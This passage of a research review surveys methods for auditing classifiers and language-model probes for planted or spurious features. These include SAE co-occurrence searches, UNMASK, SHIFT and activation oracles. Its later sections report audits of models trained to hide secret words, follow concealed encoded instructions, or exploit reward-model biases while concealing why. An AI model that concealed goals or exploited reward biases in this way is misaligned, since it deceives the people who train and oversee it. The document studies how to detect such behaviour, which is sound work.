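Part of the benchmark does help separate discovery from guessing, because it reverses the usual associations, for example by making an apron detector give higher scores to men. SAIA did worse on these classifiers than on the stereotyped versions, which Li and colleagues attribute to the language model's prior associations. SAIA's scores still rose with more rounds of experiments, so it was learning something from them. The comparison would be more useful if it included SAIA's first guess, recorded before it saw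 any images.

Faults in the image generator seem to be a smaller problem. When the researchers replaced half of the prompts with empty ones, SAIA detected the fault and adjusted in 80% of the affected trials. It also identified a tie detector's bias toward men at every level of gender bias they introduced into the generator. It needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men, presumably because it had fewer pictures of women for comparison.

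### Concepts that are present but unused

SAIA measures the classifier's output directly, so it cannot mistake a feature that the network merely represents for one that affects the score, as methods that start from activations can. *Representation Is Not Reliance* separates the two by comparing networks. It runs automated concept discovery on a network trained with a shortcut and defines each candidate by example images, so it can look for the same candidate in another network even if that network's activations represent it in a different direction.

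The second network was trained without the shortcut bias. The concepts remained separable and spatially coherent in it, and they predicted the label again when the researchers restored the shortcut's distribution in the data. A clear concept that predicts the label is therefore not enough to show that a network uses the shortcut, because such a concept can also be found in a network that never learned it. The evidence of use comes from interventions that weakened the image regions carrying the shortcut, which changed how much the predictions relied on it.

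The localised concepts could be traced through most of the first network and weakened only in the final stage, where the network pools information from different parts of the image. The gradient method reads activations near that stage, so a clearer version of the same concept might exist in an earlier layer, but the auditor would have to show that the earlier version still affects the output.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) points out that the reverse mismatch is also possible, where a feature affects the prediction before a linear probe can easily read it from the activations. So a failed search for a linear direction at one layer does not show that the network ignores the feature.

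Another check is to vary the strength of a planted association. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a shortcut to between 0% and 100% of the training images, in steps of ten percentage points, and measures how much importance an explanation method assigns to real concepts. These scores should fall as the classifier relies more on the shortcut. For the paper's own method, they correlated with the loss of accuracy at 0.85 on CelebA and 0.82 on COCO-Stuff, a dataset of everyday scenes. A method can pass this test without identifying the shortcut, so even when it shows that the real concepts matter less than they should, someone still has to find out what replaced them.

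### A comparison under shared conditions

BEE, the gradient method and SAIA were tested on different classifiers with different measures, so their results do not show which tool is best. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* comes closest to a common test, but it mainly compares ways of correcting a biased classifier. The only detection tool it tests is SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps.

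The experiments are deliberately difficult. Each has 800 training images and 200 validation images, except the one on a small medical dataset. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature agrees with the label 98% of the time, which leaves eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. The spurious features include the brightness of a background, the opacity of a watermark, gender, and the colour cast of tissue images from different hospitals.

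The study applies most correction methods once with the true labels for the spurious feature and once with labels obtained through SpRAy. SpRAy therefore succeeds if it sorts the images well enough for the correction to work, without having to describe the feature in words. In a simple example where half of the zeros in a digit dataset are red, it produces two distinct clusters, one for colour and one for shape. In the harder experiments, according to the study, SpRAy struggled with complex features and severe imbalance. Gender was a particular problem because the classifier could use many parts of the face, much as in the gradient method's results on CelebA.

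These conditions would probably hinder the other tools too. With two validation images in each minority group, the gradient method might have only two informative false negatives and two informative false positives per class. One image could then move a concept's score by 0.25, enough to cross the 0.55 threshold. BEE does not need misclassified images, but its captions would have to mention the opacity of a watermark. SAIA could generate as many images as needed, provided that its generator could give tissue one hospital's colour cast without changing anything else.

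## Automated discovery of planted correlations in text

Text is easier to test than images in one respect, because a short program can find every passage that contains a given string. Three recent studies use automated tools to look for planted or suspected associations in text, but none aims to audit a probe on a model's activations. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) searches datasets for features that occur together. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks candidate features in datasets of human preferences, and *UNMASK* examines whole text classifiers. A dataset search can supply candidates for a probe audit, but someone still has to check whether the probe relies on them.

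### Odd pairings in 10,000 texts

Jiang and colleagues had a language model write texts that combine features which rarely go together: Croatian with lots of emojis, the rules of baseball in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. They mixed these into ordinary documents from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, with the planted texts making up 0.1% to 1% of a corpus of 10,000 documents. The economics texts count as two pairings, economics with academic tone and economics with conservatism.

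To find the pairings, they ran every text through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded which of an SAE's 65,536 latents became active in it. For each pair of latents i and j, they then calculated the normalised pointwise mutual information,

NPMI(i, j) = ln[P(i, j) / (P(i)·P(j))] / (−ln P(i, j)),

where P(i) is the share of texts in which latent i is active and P(i, j) is the share in which both are. The result is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet". The filter therefore keeps only pairs with an NPMI above 0.8 whose labels have a semantic similarity below 0.2.

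The filter works best when both features are rare. Suppose 50 texts are in Croatian and all of them contain emojis. If emojis also appear in 50 other texts, the NPMI is ln 100 / ln 200, or 0.87. If they appear in 450 other texts instead, the NPMI falls to 0.57 and the filter excludes the pair.

Jiang and colleagues report that the SAE recovered the planted pairings, which made up a larger share of the surviving pairs as the injection rate rose. They counted a pair as a match if its labels contained certain keywords. For the Croatian texts, one label had to mention Croatian, Russian or Slavic and the other emojis or emoticons. For the baseball texts, the keywords for slang included "valley girl", which was probably chosen after seeing the labels. Several keywords are word stems, which suggests that the rule matches parts of words. If so, a latent for informal language would count as academic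 tone, because "informal" contains the keyword "formal". Applying the same keywords to the corpus without the planted texts would show how many matches are accidental.

For comparison, a language model read the corpus in ten batches of 1,000 texts and listed up to ten correlations per batch. The table shows the number of batches for which the model listed each planted pairing.

| Planted pairing | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
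|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian and emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball and slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics and academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics and conservatism | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The language model was unreliable, and in a smaller test its answers changed when the researchers shuffled the texts. But its task was harder because at 0.2% each batch contained only about two planted texts, while the SAE's counts covered the whole corpus. At 0.5%, the model's combined list of up to 100 candidates included all four pairings. A fair comparison would use the same number of candidates from each method.

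### From pairings to labels

An engineer auditing a deception probe has a different problem, because one of the two correlated features is the label, which applies to half of her passages. Suppose the SAE had one latent that was active on exactly the deceptive passages and another that was active on exactly the passages with initials. At an agreement rate of 0.95, the two latents would have an NPMI of 0.86. At 0.9, their NPMI would be 0.74, which is below the cut-off, although the flip rate in the earlier worked example was still 73%. If the initials appeared in 10% of deceptive passages and no honest ones, the NPMI would be only 0.23.

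The similarity filter could also remove a real confound. For example, it might discard the pairing of hedging with deception as too obvious, because the two are close in meaning. Jiang and colleagues also skip latents with syntactic labels in this search, because they consider syntactic features less interesting. That would probably exclude the full stop in the engineer's original data.

It would be more useful to compare how often each latent is active in the two classes. Jiang and colleagues tested this on responses that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones and on film descriptions from different genres. GPT-5 graded how well the five latents with the largest differences matched the right answer, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 otherwise. The SAE averaged 0.80 for tones and 0.75 for genres. GPT-5 scored 0.78 and 0.90 when it read the two datasets and described the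 main difference. The SAE therefore has no clear advantage when a difference is present throughout the dataset, although it can use fewer tokens. In other comparisons, the language-model methods used two to eight times as many.

One of their searches led to a test of a trained model. In 10,000 fine-tuning examples for the language model Tulu-3, latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts co-occurred with a latent for "hope" in the responses. Many responses to mathematics questions contained "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the data. The language-model search did not find this association.

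The researchers then wrote new prompts that varied the suspected triggers. Tulu-3 had learned to use the sentence, especially when a question had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes for coding questions too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never used it. That model is an imperfect control because its fine-tuning differed in many other ways, but varying the prompts gives good evidence about which features mattered.

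### Footnote marks on jokes

Spangher and colleagues collected 2.8 million texts with records of human preferences, such as upvotes for jokes and decisions to accept papers. They wanted to know how well written criteria capture these preferences compared with a model trained directly on the texts. Because the trained model might do better only by picking up accidents of data collection, they audited every candidate criterion to decide whether it measures quality or is spurious.

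A language model first scores each text on the criterion. The validation then uses four statistical tests:

- The scramble test shuffles the words of each text and scores it again. If the scores still predict the label, the criterion probably depends on vocabulary, length or punctuation. An AUC more than 0.10 away from 0.5 raises a flag.
- The surface regression measures how much of the variance in the scores length and formatting explain. A share above 0.5 raises a flag.
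- The fingerprint test trains a classifier to predict the label from short sequences of characters. A correlation above 0.5 between its output and the criterion's scores raises a flag.
- The stratum test compares only texts with the same value of a suspected confound. If the criterion's AUC falls by more than 0.08, the confound was probably responsible.

Finally, a language model decides whether the criterion concerns the quality of the work or how the data were collected. Spangher and colleagues argue that statistics alone cannot distinguish the two. For example, a longer story may get more upvotes because it is better or because of how the stories were sampled.

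To validate the audit, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. The mark alone predicted popularity with an AUC of 0.5 + (0.55 − 0.15)/2 = 0.70. They wrote one criterion that described the mark literally and another that disguised it as "typographic closure after the punchline". Two genuine criteria served as controls: whether the joke has a clear reveal and whether its point is quotable.

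| Criterion | AUC on scrambled text | Variance explained by surface features | Correlation with fingerprint | AUC overall, then within strata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark, disguised | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.70, 0.50 |
| Mark, literal | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.71, 0.50 |
| Control, clear reveal | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.59, 0.59 |
| Control, quotable point | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.62, 0.63 |

Both planted criteria triggered three of the four flags, and the controls triggered none. The scramble test did not detect the mark because shuffling moved the mark away from the end of the joke. None of the 112 criteria recorded as measuring quality triggered a flag either. If these criteria were independent, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be about 2.6%.

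However, the statistical tests flagged only 6 of the 68 criteria that were recorded as spurious. The other 62 depended on the language model's verdict. This result is a much better guide to the tests' sensitivity than the footnote mark, which is about as simple as a planted feature can be. It is still imperfect, because the 68 criteria seem to have been labelled spurious by the same kind of verdict.

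The language model classified all nine test criteria correctly without knowing which were planted. It had also got all 156 planted pairs right across 39 rounds of searching for criteria. In a later search, on questions from Mathematics Stack Exchange, both auditing models missed a planted item in two of the five rounds.

### What surfaced without a name

The footnote experiment is a named test, because the researchers wrote the criteria themselves, included the footnote mark among the predictors in the surface regression, and used it to define the strata. Only the fingerprint test could have responded to the mark without their help, and its output still had to be compared with a criterion. So the experiment does not test whether a discovery method would have proposed the mark.

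They also resampled the jokes so that the popular ones came from later years. The audit flagged the posting date, but this was a column in the data that they already had reason to suspect.

The accidental leaks that Spangher and colleagues had found earlier are a better test of discovery. In a dataset of code changes, the marker "[WIP]", for work in progress, appeared in 1,848 titles. The fingerprint classifier ranked it among the character sequences that best predicted whether a change was accepted, so a reader could have found it without already suspecting it. The classifier's top sequences did not include an automatic merge notice that appeared in 85 of 141,644 titles. A search for listed pieces of text caught the notice, but someone has to list it first. Spangher and colleagues nevertheless say the audit recovered these leaks unaided.

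The most striking leak came from a caption contest and resembles the engineer's full stop. The finalists' captions had typographic quotation marks because they came from the magazine, while the other entries had straight ones or none. A classifier on text embeddings separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.996. After a first clean-up, a character-based classifier still scored between 0.61 and 0.667, compared with about 0.565 for a word-based one. To explain the gap, the researchers looked at punctuation and found, among other differences, that 85% of finalists ended in a full stop, compared with 69% of the other captions. An experimenter could easily compare character-based and word-based classifiers on a probe's training passages in the same way.

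The audit also roughly measures how much a trained model's score overlaps with spurious features. For joke upvotes, Spangher and colleagues used 58 features they had declared spurious to predict the model's score, then subtracted the prediction. The AUC fell from 0.747 to 0.641. When they first shuffled the features across jokes, it fell by only 0.004. This is strong evidence that the score overlaps with the spurious features, but not that the model relies on them, because the subtraction also removes any real quality that happens to correlate with those features.

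### Estimating how much a search has missed

A search for criteria may miss some useful ones. Spangher and colleagues estimate the value of the missed criteria with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. If most animals in a second catch already have marks from the first, few remain uncaught. Similarly, if a language model keeps proposing the same criteria, it has probably already proposed most of the ones it is likely to.

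Let μ be the probability that the next proposal is new. The estimate of μ is the share of proposals in the last round that had not appeared before. If the search so far has raised the AUC by G, the bound on the total value of the undiscovered criteria is

G·μ / (1 − μ).

This assumes that the search finds the more valuable criteria first, so that undiscovered criteria are worth no more, relative to their chance of being proposed, than those already found. For upvotes on short stories, μ was 0.367 and G was 0.015, which gives a bound of 0.009. The discovered criteria had an AUC of 0.665, compared with 0.792 for the trained model, so by this estimate undiscovered criteria could close only a small part of the gap.

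The bound does not always hold. To test it, the researchers cut seven searches short at a total of 30 points and compared the bound at each point with the later gain. The detailed results show 18 successes, two borderline cases and ten failures, although a footnote in the paper reports 30 successes out of 30. Most failures came early, and from the third round onward the bound held in 13 of 16 cases. More worryingly, criteria from other discovery methods added more than the bound allowed on ten of 13 tasks. The formula also gives a bound of zero when a search gains nothing, even if most of the search's proposals are still new.

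Planted features fit the assumption especially poorly because the experimenter chooses a feature that the auditor is unlikely to guess and makes sure it has a large effect. If each proposal has a 0.1% chance of naming the initials, the chance that 450 independent proposals all miss them is 0.999⁴⁵⁰, or 64%. Capture-recapture would still be useful for deciding when another round is unlikely to help, but a low estimate would not rule out an unusual confound in the probe.

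### Rules that a program can run

The main experiments in *UNMASK* use BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The models predict whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, writing each as a one-line program that returns true or false for any text. For the engineer's passages, one of these rules might check whether the last four characters are "J.R.". Another language model checks each rule against examples and sends it back for rewriting if it is faulty. Statistical tests then select the rules that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part.

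The next step is to examine counterexamples, where the rule is true but the correct label differs from the one usually associated with the rule. If the classifier predicts the associated label more often on these examples than on examples without the feature, the rule goes on to the causal test.

GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the feature but should leave the correct answer unchanged. The program confirms that the feature is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. The classifier counts as relying on the feature if the edits significantly lower its probability for the label associated with the feature, by more than 3 percentage points on average. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

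On MNLI, the tool selected ten features, including several forms of word overlap between the two sentences and negation in the second sentence. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, with the same result in all three training runs. One rule matched pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second. Its odds ratio in the data was 10, so a search of the dataset alone would have ranked it highly, but neither classifier relied on it.

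These results do not test whether a method can recover planted features, because nobody planted any. A language model can also recall biases as well known as those in MNLI even when the labels are withheld.

*UNMASK* has no planted control or clean twin. Its closest equivalent to a negative control is a test on sentiment classifiers, where most of the selected features were words that express sentiment. The causal test found no reliance on any of the 13 features with enough examples. *UNMASK* treats this result as correct because the classifier should detect such words. But an edit that removes "dreadful" while preserving a review's negative meaning must leave or add other negative words, so the prediction would hardly change even if the classifier depended on such words.

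When several verified features occur in the same text, the edit removes them together, so the resulting shift may overstate the effect of each one. On CivilComments, all ten selected features passed this joint test with both classifiers, but one failed for BERT when the edits had to leave the other features in place.

The tool could also have trouble with a very strong planted feature. At an agreement rate of 1, the screening step has no counterexamples to use. An optional filter also removes features that appear in nearly all examples of a class, because they may define the class. It could therefore exclude initials planted in 95% of deceptive passages. An experimenter would need to switch off that filter and supply passages that break the association.

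### Features each search could miss

A planted tone or argument has no fixed surface form. Because each *UNMASK* rule must be an exact program, the tool would miss it unless a word or length pattern happened to accompany it. When the tool searched a dataset of preferences between model responses, none of its 95 candidates for instruction-following was significant. The paper acknowledges that this could mean either that there was no surface pattern or that the rules could not express it. SAE latents and the written criteria of Spangher and colleagues can represent tone, but few of the spurious criteria in that group's work were flagged, which suggests that statistics alone would often fail to identify tone as a confound.

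Rare features are easiest to find with the SAE, which checks every latent on every text and could pick out ten planted texts among 10,000. The fingerprint classifier missed the merge notice, which appeared in 0.06% of titles. *UNMASK* draws 5,000 examples for discovery, so a feature in 0.1% of texts would appear in about five of them. With two equally common classes, all five would fall in a given class by chance about 3% of the time. Even if the language model identified the feature, its correlation with the class would not be significant after correcting for the many rules tested.

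The SAE's set of concepts is fixed once training ends, and missing labels can reduce the usable set further. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents that Jiang and colleagues used had descriptions, apparently because Goodfire, which trained the SAE, had removed many of the descriptions for harmful content. This could matter for a probe that detects harmful requests, because some of its most likely confounds involve that kind of content.

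A language model can propose things that no dictionary contains, but it also misses some. On CivilComments, where mentions of certain groups predict toxicity, *UNMASK* recovered six of the eight identities that the dataset labels and missed "male" and "female". Ranking single words by their association with the label did worse, since the top ten were all insults. Word ranking might well do better than a language model at finding a planted nonsense word, because a word count includes every word in the passages, while a language model may dismiss an odd one as a typo.

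## Reading a language-model probe through its activations

A tool with access to the model's activations and the probe's weights can look directly for features that affect the probe's score, which a search of the training texts cannot do. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* on probes that had learned gender instead of profession. They used SAE latents to find and remove the probes' reliance on gender.

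### Removing gender from a profession probe

Marks and colleagues used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labeled with each subject's profession and gender. They trained their probes only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly (q = 1). They averaged each biography's activations over its tokens and fitted a logistic regression to the averages, once for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and once for Gemma-2-2B.

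They then tested the probes on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The Pythia probe got 61.9% of the professions right, and its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time. These figures imply that it was right about 99% of the time when gender fitted the training pattern and about a quarter of the time when it didn't, so it clearly relied on gender.

Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), uses SAEs at many points in the model, including layers before the one the probe reads. It estimates how much setting each latent to zero would change the probe's loss and keeps the latents with the largest effects. This left 67 latents for Pythia and 46 for Gemma.

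The researchers looked up each of these latents on Neuronpedia, a website that shows which texts activate a latent most and which words it makes the model more likely to produce. For example, they kept a latent for words such as "nurse" and "RN" and rejected one that responded to female-related words in biographies of women. They rejected 55 latents for Pythia and 43 for Gemma and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the probe on the same biographies of male professors and female nurses.

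Each cell of the table gives profession accuracy, gender accuracy and worst-group accuracy, in that order. A probe that ignores gender should have a gender accuracy of about 50%.

| Treatment | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 / 87.4 / 24.4 | 67.7 / 81.9 / 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 / 87.5 / 24.4 | 67.3 / 82.3 / 18.0 |
| Rejected latents removed | 88.5 / 54.0 / 76.0 | 76.0 / 51.5 / 50.0 |
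| Rejected latents removed, probe retrained | 93.1 / 52.0 / 89.0 | 95.0 / 52.4 / 92.9 |
| Latents chosen with gender labels removed | 88.5 / 54.3 / 62.9 | 80.8 / 53.7 / 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels removed | 75.5 / 73.2 / 41.5 | 65.1 / 84.3 / 5.6 |
| Probe limited to profession keywords | 83.3 / 60.1 / 67.7 | 90.2 / 50.1 / 86.7 |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 93.0 / 49.4 / 91.9 | 95.0 / 50.6 / 93.1 |

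After retraining, both probes did nearly as well as probes trained on balanced data. Retraining could easily have restored the reliance on gender, since gender still predicted every label. Removing the latents probably prevented this by taking most of the usable information about gender out of the activations. Selecting latents by the judgements also worked about as well as selecting them with gender labels, which did worse on Pythia's worst group and slightly better on Gemma's.

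The size of the improvement for Gemma calls for some caution. Many layers gave equally accurate probes on the training task, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to choose the layer where the original probe generalised worst. They say they did this to leave the most room for improvement.

The keyword probe shows why better accuracy does not prove that a method has discovered the spurious feature. Its only inputs were 20 numbers measuring how similar a biography's activation was to those of words such as "hospital", "nurse" and "tenure". On Gemma, the probe raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7%, although nobody had examined the original probe or identified gender as the problem. For SHIFT, the evidence of discovery is in the choice of latents, so it matters how the researchers chose them.

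### How blind was the judge?

Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT can remove unintended signals without anyone knowing in advance what they are. In this test, however, they knew what the signal was because they had built the association with gender into the training data. They also judged the latents themselves, and the paper describes no blinding.

An outside judge would also have had strong hints that the confound was gender. Bias in Bios is a well-known dataset for studying gender bias, and the task of telling nurses from professors suggests gender to almost anyone. A language model asked to guess the confound without access to the probe would probably list gender first.

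However, the latents were easy to interpret. Many in the Pythia probe's list detected gendered pronouns or names. Members of a machine-learning community rated the 30 most influential latents at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 52.8 for random latents and 36.0 for the most influential neurons. A judge who knew nothing about the association would probably have noticed so many latents about gender.

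The judge also didn't need to be very selective. For Gemma, the researchers rejected 43 of the 46 latents, so someone who rejected everything would have agreed with them 93% of the time. The random control does not address this. It hardly changed the probe, which suggests that the random latents came from the full dictionaries and were mostly unrelated to the task. A stricter control would remove 43 latents at random from the list of 46, or all 46, and then retrain the probe.

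The experiment also doesn't measure a false-alarm rate. Marks and colleagues could have used the probe trained on balanced data as a control, but they used it only to show what accuracy was achievable. They could have mixed its latents with those of the biased probe and given them to a judge who knew the intended task but not which probe each latent came from.

In SHIFT, the judge also decides only whether a latent is relevant and never has to name the confound. This is enough to repair a probe, and a later benchmark scored SAEs on such repairs, but an open-discovery test also needs a report that someone can match to the planted feature. A harder and fairer test would be to plant a feature that the task does not suggest, such as the initials "J.R.", and ask the judge to describe it.

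### Dividing a probe's score among latents

SHIFT has to estimate the effects of latents in earlier layers because the model transforms them before they reach the probe. For latents in the layer that a linear probe reads, the calculation is exact. Let x and x′ be the activations for two passages, and let e and e′ be the parts of those activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Then

w·x′ − w·x = Σ (w·d_i)(z′_i − z_i) + w·(e′ − e).

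Each latent's contribution is the probe's weight along that latent's direction, multiplied by the change in the latent's activation. An auditor who doesn't know what was planted can't compare passages with and without it, but she can compare the average deceptive passage with the average honest one. The formula still holds because it is linear. If the probe averages activations over tokens, she should run the SAE on each token and then average the results, because the SAE's encoder is not linear.

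She then ranks the latents by contribution and reads the texts that activate the top ones. She can still miss the planted feature, even when the probe relies heavily on it. In the invented example below, every deceptive passage ends in "J.R." and no honest one does. The average scores of the two classes differ by 10.

| Latent, by its label | Weight along its direction | Difference in activation | Contribution |
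|---|---|---|---|
| Denying an accusation | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| False claims about products | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Business letters | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Keeping secrets | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Flattery | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Requests for money | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Eight latents active on the initials | 0.5 each | 1.0 each | 0.5 each, 4.0 in total |
| Reconstruction error | – | – | 1.2 |

The eight latents might have labels such as "abbreviations", "capital J", "authors' names" and "ends of documents". Together they account for 40% of the difference, more than the four latents about deception. That share is close to the strongest reliance on gender that Klein measured in accurate Qwen probes, 0.42 on the same scale. But an auditor who reads only the top six latents won't see any of these eight. She might reject "business letters" and "requests for money" as irrelevant, remove them and believe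 she has repaired the probe, although it would respond to the initials exactly as before.

One remedy is to keep reading latents until they explain a set share of the difference. The top six explain only 48%, and reaching 80% would take seven of the eight latents for the initials. Another remedy is to group latents that are active on the same tokens and rank the groups by total contribution, which would put the initials first. Grouping by passage would not work here because all the deceptive passages have initials, so latents for deception and latents for initials would tend to be active in the same passages.

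The auditor should also check the size of the reconstruction error. If the SAE has no latents for the initials, their effect will be in the error, and reading more latents won't reveal it. Marks and colleagues had a related problem with Gemma, where some latents were active mainly on the marker at the start of a text. These latents can have large effects, but the researchers could not interpret them and left them in place.

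Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, also point out that an SAE can split one concept into several, such as "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They instead learn only a few directions, chosen to explain a model's behaviour. The method sorts inputs into groups by the model's output and assumes that, for some pairs of groups, changing one concept is enough to move an input from one group to the other. On artificial data with two or three known factors, the directions it learned had an average correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the true factors, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for simpler methods.

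With so few directions, a planted feature would be less likely to be split across several of them. But the method needs groups that differ in only one concept. If the initials accompany every deceptive passage and no honest one, the data contain no such groups, and the method could not separate the initials from deception. Someone would still have to name the directions it finds.

### What reader models have found in audits

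Reader models could make the naming step easier because they describe activations in words. The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues are copies of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. To show an oracle an activation v, the researchers add it to the oracle's own activation h at an early layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖.

The oracle therefore receives the direction of v but not its length. Once the oracle is trained, the researchers can also use it on fine-tuned versions of the model that it was not trained on.

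Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B each hinted at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. In another test, a version of Llama 3.3 70B followed hidden instructions in an encoded part of the prompt. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the earlier methods.

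These tests are easier than open discovery because the question given to the oracle specifies the kind of answer expected. The researchers also wrote two questions for each test and kept the one that worked better on a separate set of prompts.

In a third, more open test, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and asked "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An auditing agent used the answers to guess what the model had learned from fine-tuning. The agent scored 2 out of 5 on average, where 2 means that it identified the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice. It scored about the same with an earlier tool that needed tuning for each task. The oracle can therefore get useful information from a difference between activations, although it was never trained on one.

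In the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one model describes activations in words and another reconstructs the activations from the description. Both start as copies of the model under study and are first trained on text summaries written by Claude, because without this step the descriptions are nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. The trained autoencoders explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

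The main audit used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included documents about an invented study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting these biases.

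Agents with the autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, for example through a latent for chocolate in recipes, but not the idea connecting them. The autoencoder result is probably the best evidence that a reader model can help find something nobody has named. But it comes from an audit of a whole language model, and there are three reasons for caution in applying it to planted probes.

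- The autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of individual habits that the agents found. A planted feature in a probe is more like one of those habits than like the motive behind them.
- The researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. Versions trained at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown feature would not know which layer to choose.
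- They adjusted the grading rules after finding that an earlier version gave too little credit for evidence from the model's internals. They checked the new rules against 22 reports that they had graded by hand and then froze them, but this is weaker than writing the matching rule before seeing any reports.

The autoencoder also helped explain a problem that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had decided, from weak cues, that the user's first language was Russian, so the researchers looked for faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated but the response had not. They argue that an unprompted description is stronger evidence than an answer to "Does the model think the user is Russian?", because the question suggests an answer.

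The descriptions would probably be less precise for the initials. They get themes right more often than details, so "a signed letter" is a more likely description than "J.R.". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. This check is more useful for a topic or tone than for a feature that occupies only the last few tokens of a passage.

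### Blind spots in the reader

A reader model can miss information that is plainly present in an activation. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They trained oracles on activations from the original model, from a model hiding the same word as the test model, or from a model hiding a different word.

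The worst results came from oracles trained on the same word that the test model hid. On models that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on the word game, these oracles named the word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a different word and 94% for the oracle trained on the original model. When a test model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on "moon" did the opposite.

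A linear probe on the oracle's activations could still identify the missing word far better than chance. Removing the oracle's extra trained weights from layers 18 to 23 also made the correct word more likely again, which suggests that the oracle had learned not to pass the information on to its answer.

The study covers one base model and five words, and the effect was weaker for models trained to refuse questions about the secret. The result is still a good reason not to train a reader on the passages used in an audit, because the reader may learn to ignore the initials if they appear in nearly all of those passages. A natural language autoencoder could in principle have the same problem, since the reconstructing model can learn to supply anything that is always present, even when the description omits it.

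The 94% figure is also much higher than the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues report for a similar game. Their models came from a different family and were fine-tuned mostly on ordinary conversations, which may have made the word harder to read. A reader's success rate on one set of planted secrets is therefore a poor predictor of its success rate on another.

### Confidence and lists of candidates

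*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* measures how much easier the word game becomes when the auditor has a list of possible answers. It tests four oracles on 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples per method for each oracle. In one condition, the oracle writes its answer freely. In the other, the researchers calculate the probability the oracle assigns to each of the 20 words and take the highest as its answer. Guessing at random from the list would be right 5% of the time.

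| Oracle | Free answer | Choice from 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Most wrong free answers were generic, such as "secret" or "password", or empty, rather than other words from the list. For a third to a half of these samples, scoring the list still found the right word. An oracle can therefore have the information but leave it out of a free answer, so results from a list overestimate how well it would do at open discovery.

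For a probe audit, a list of the initials and 19 other features falls between a named test and open discovery. The list also needs a "none of these" option. Otherwise the oracle will name a feature for every clean twin, and some of those answers will match the planted feature by chance.

Asking an oracle how confident it is does not help identify its wrong answers. The Gemma-2-9B oracle answered "100" almost every time. Across the four oracles, stated confidence separated right from wrong free answers with an AUC of 0.40 to 0.53, which is no better than guessing. Asking the same question 20 times and measuring how often the most common answer came up worked much better, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.89 at the standard sampling temperature.

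However, agreement would not expose a reader that outputs "hedging" for every deception probe, because it may do so 20 times out of 20. The secret-word game does not reveal this problem well either, because a fixed answer can be right for only one word in 20.

### The missing test of a probe's weights

In all four of these studies, the reader model receives activations or differences between activations, not the weight vector of any probe. The studies therefore provide no direct evidence that a reader can name a planted feature from a probe's weights without being told what the feature is.

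A reader given only activations may describe initials that the probe does not use. Giving it the probe's weight vector w instead may not solve this, because w is not an activation, and even a perfect description of w's direction could be misleading.

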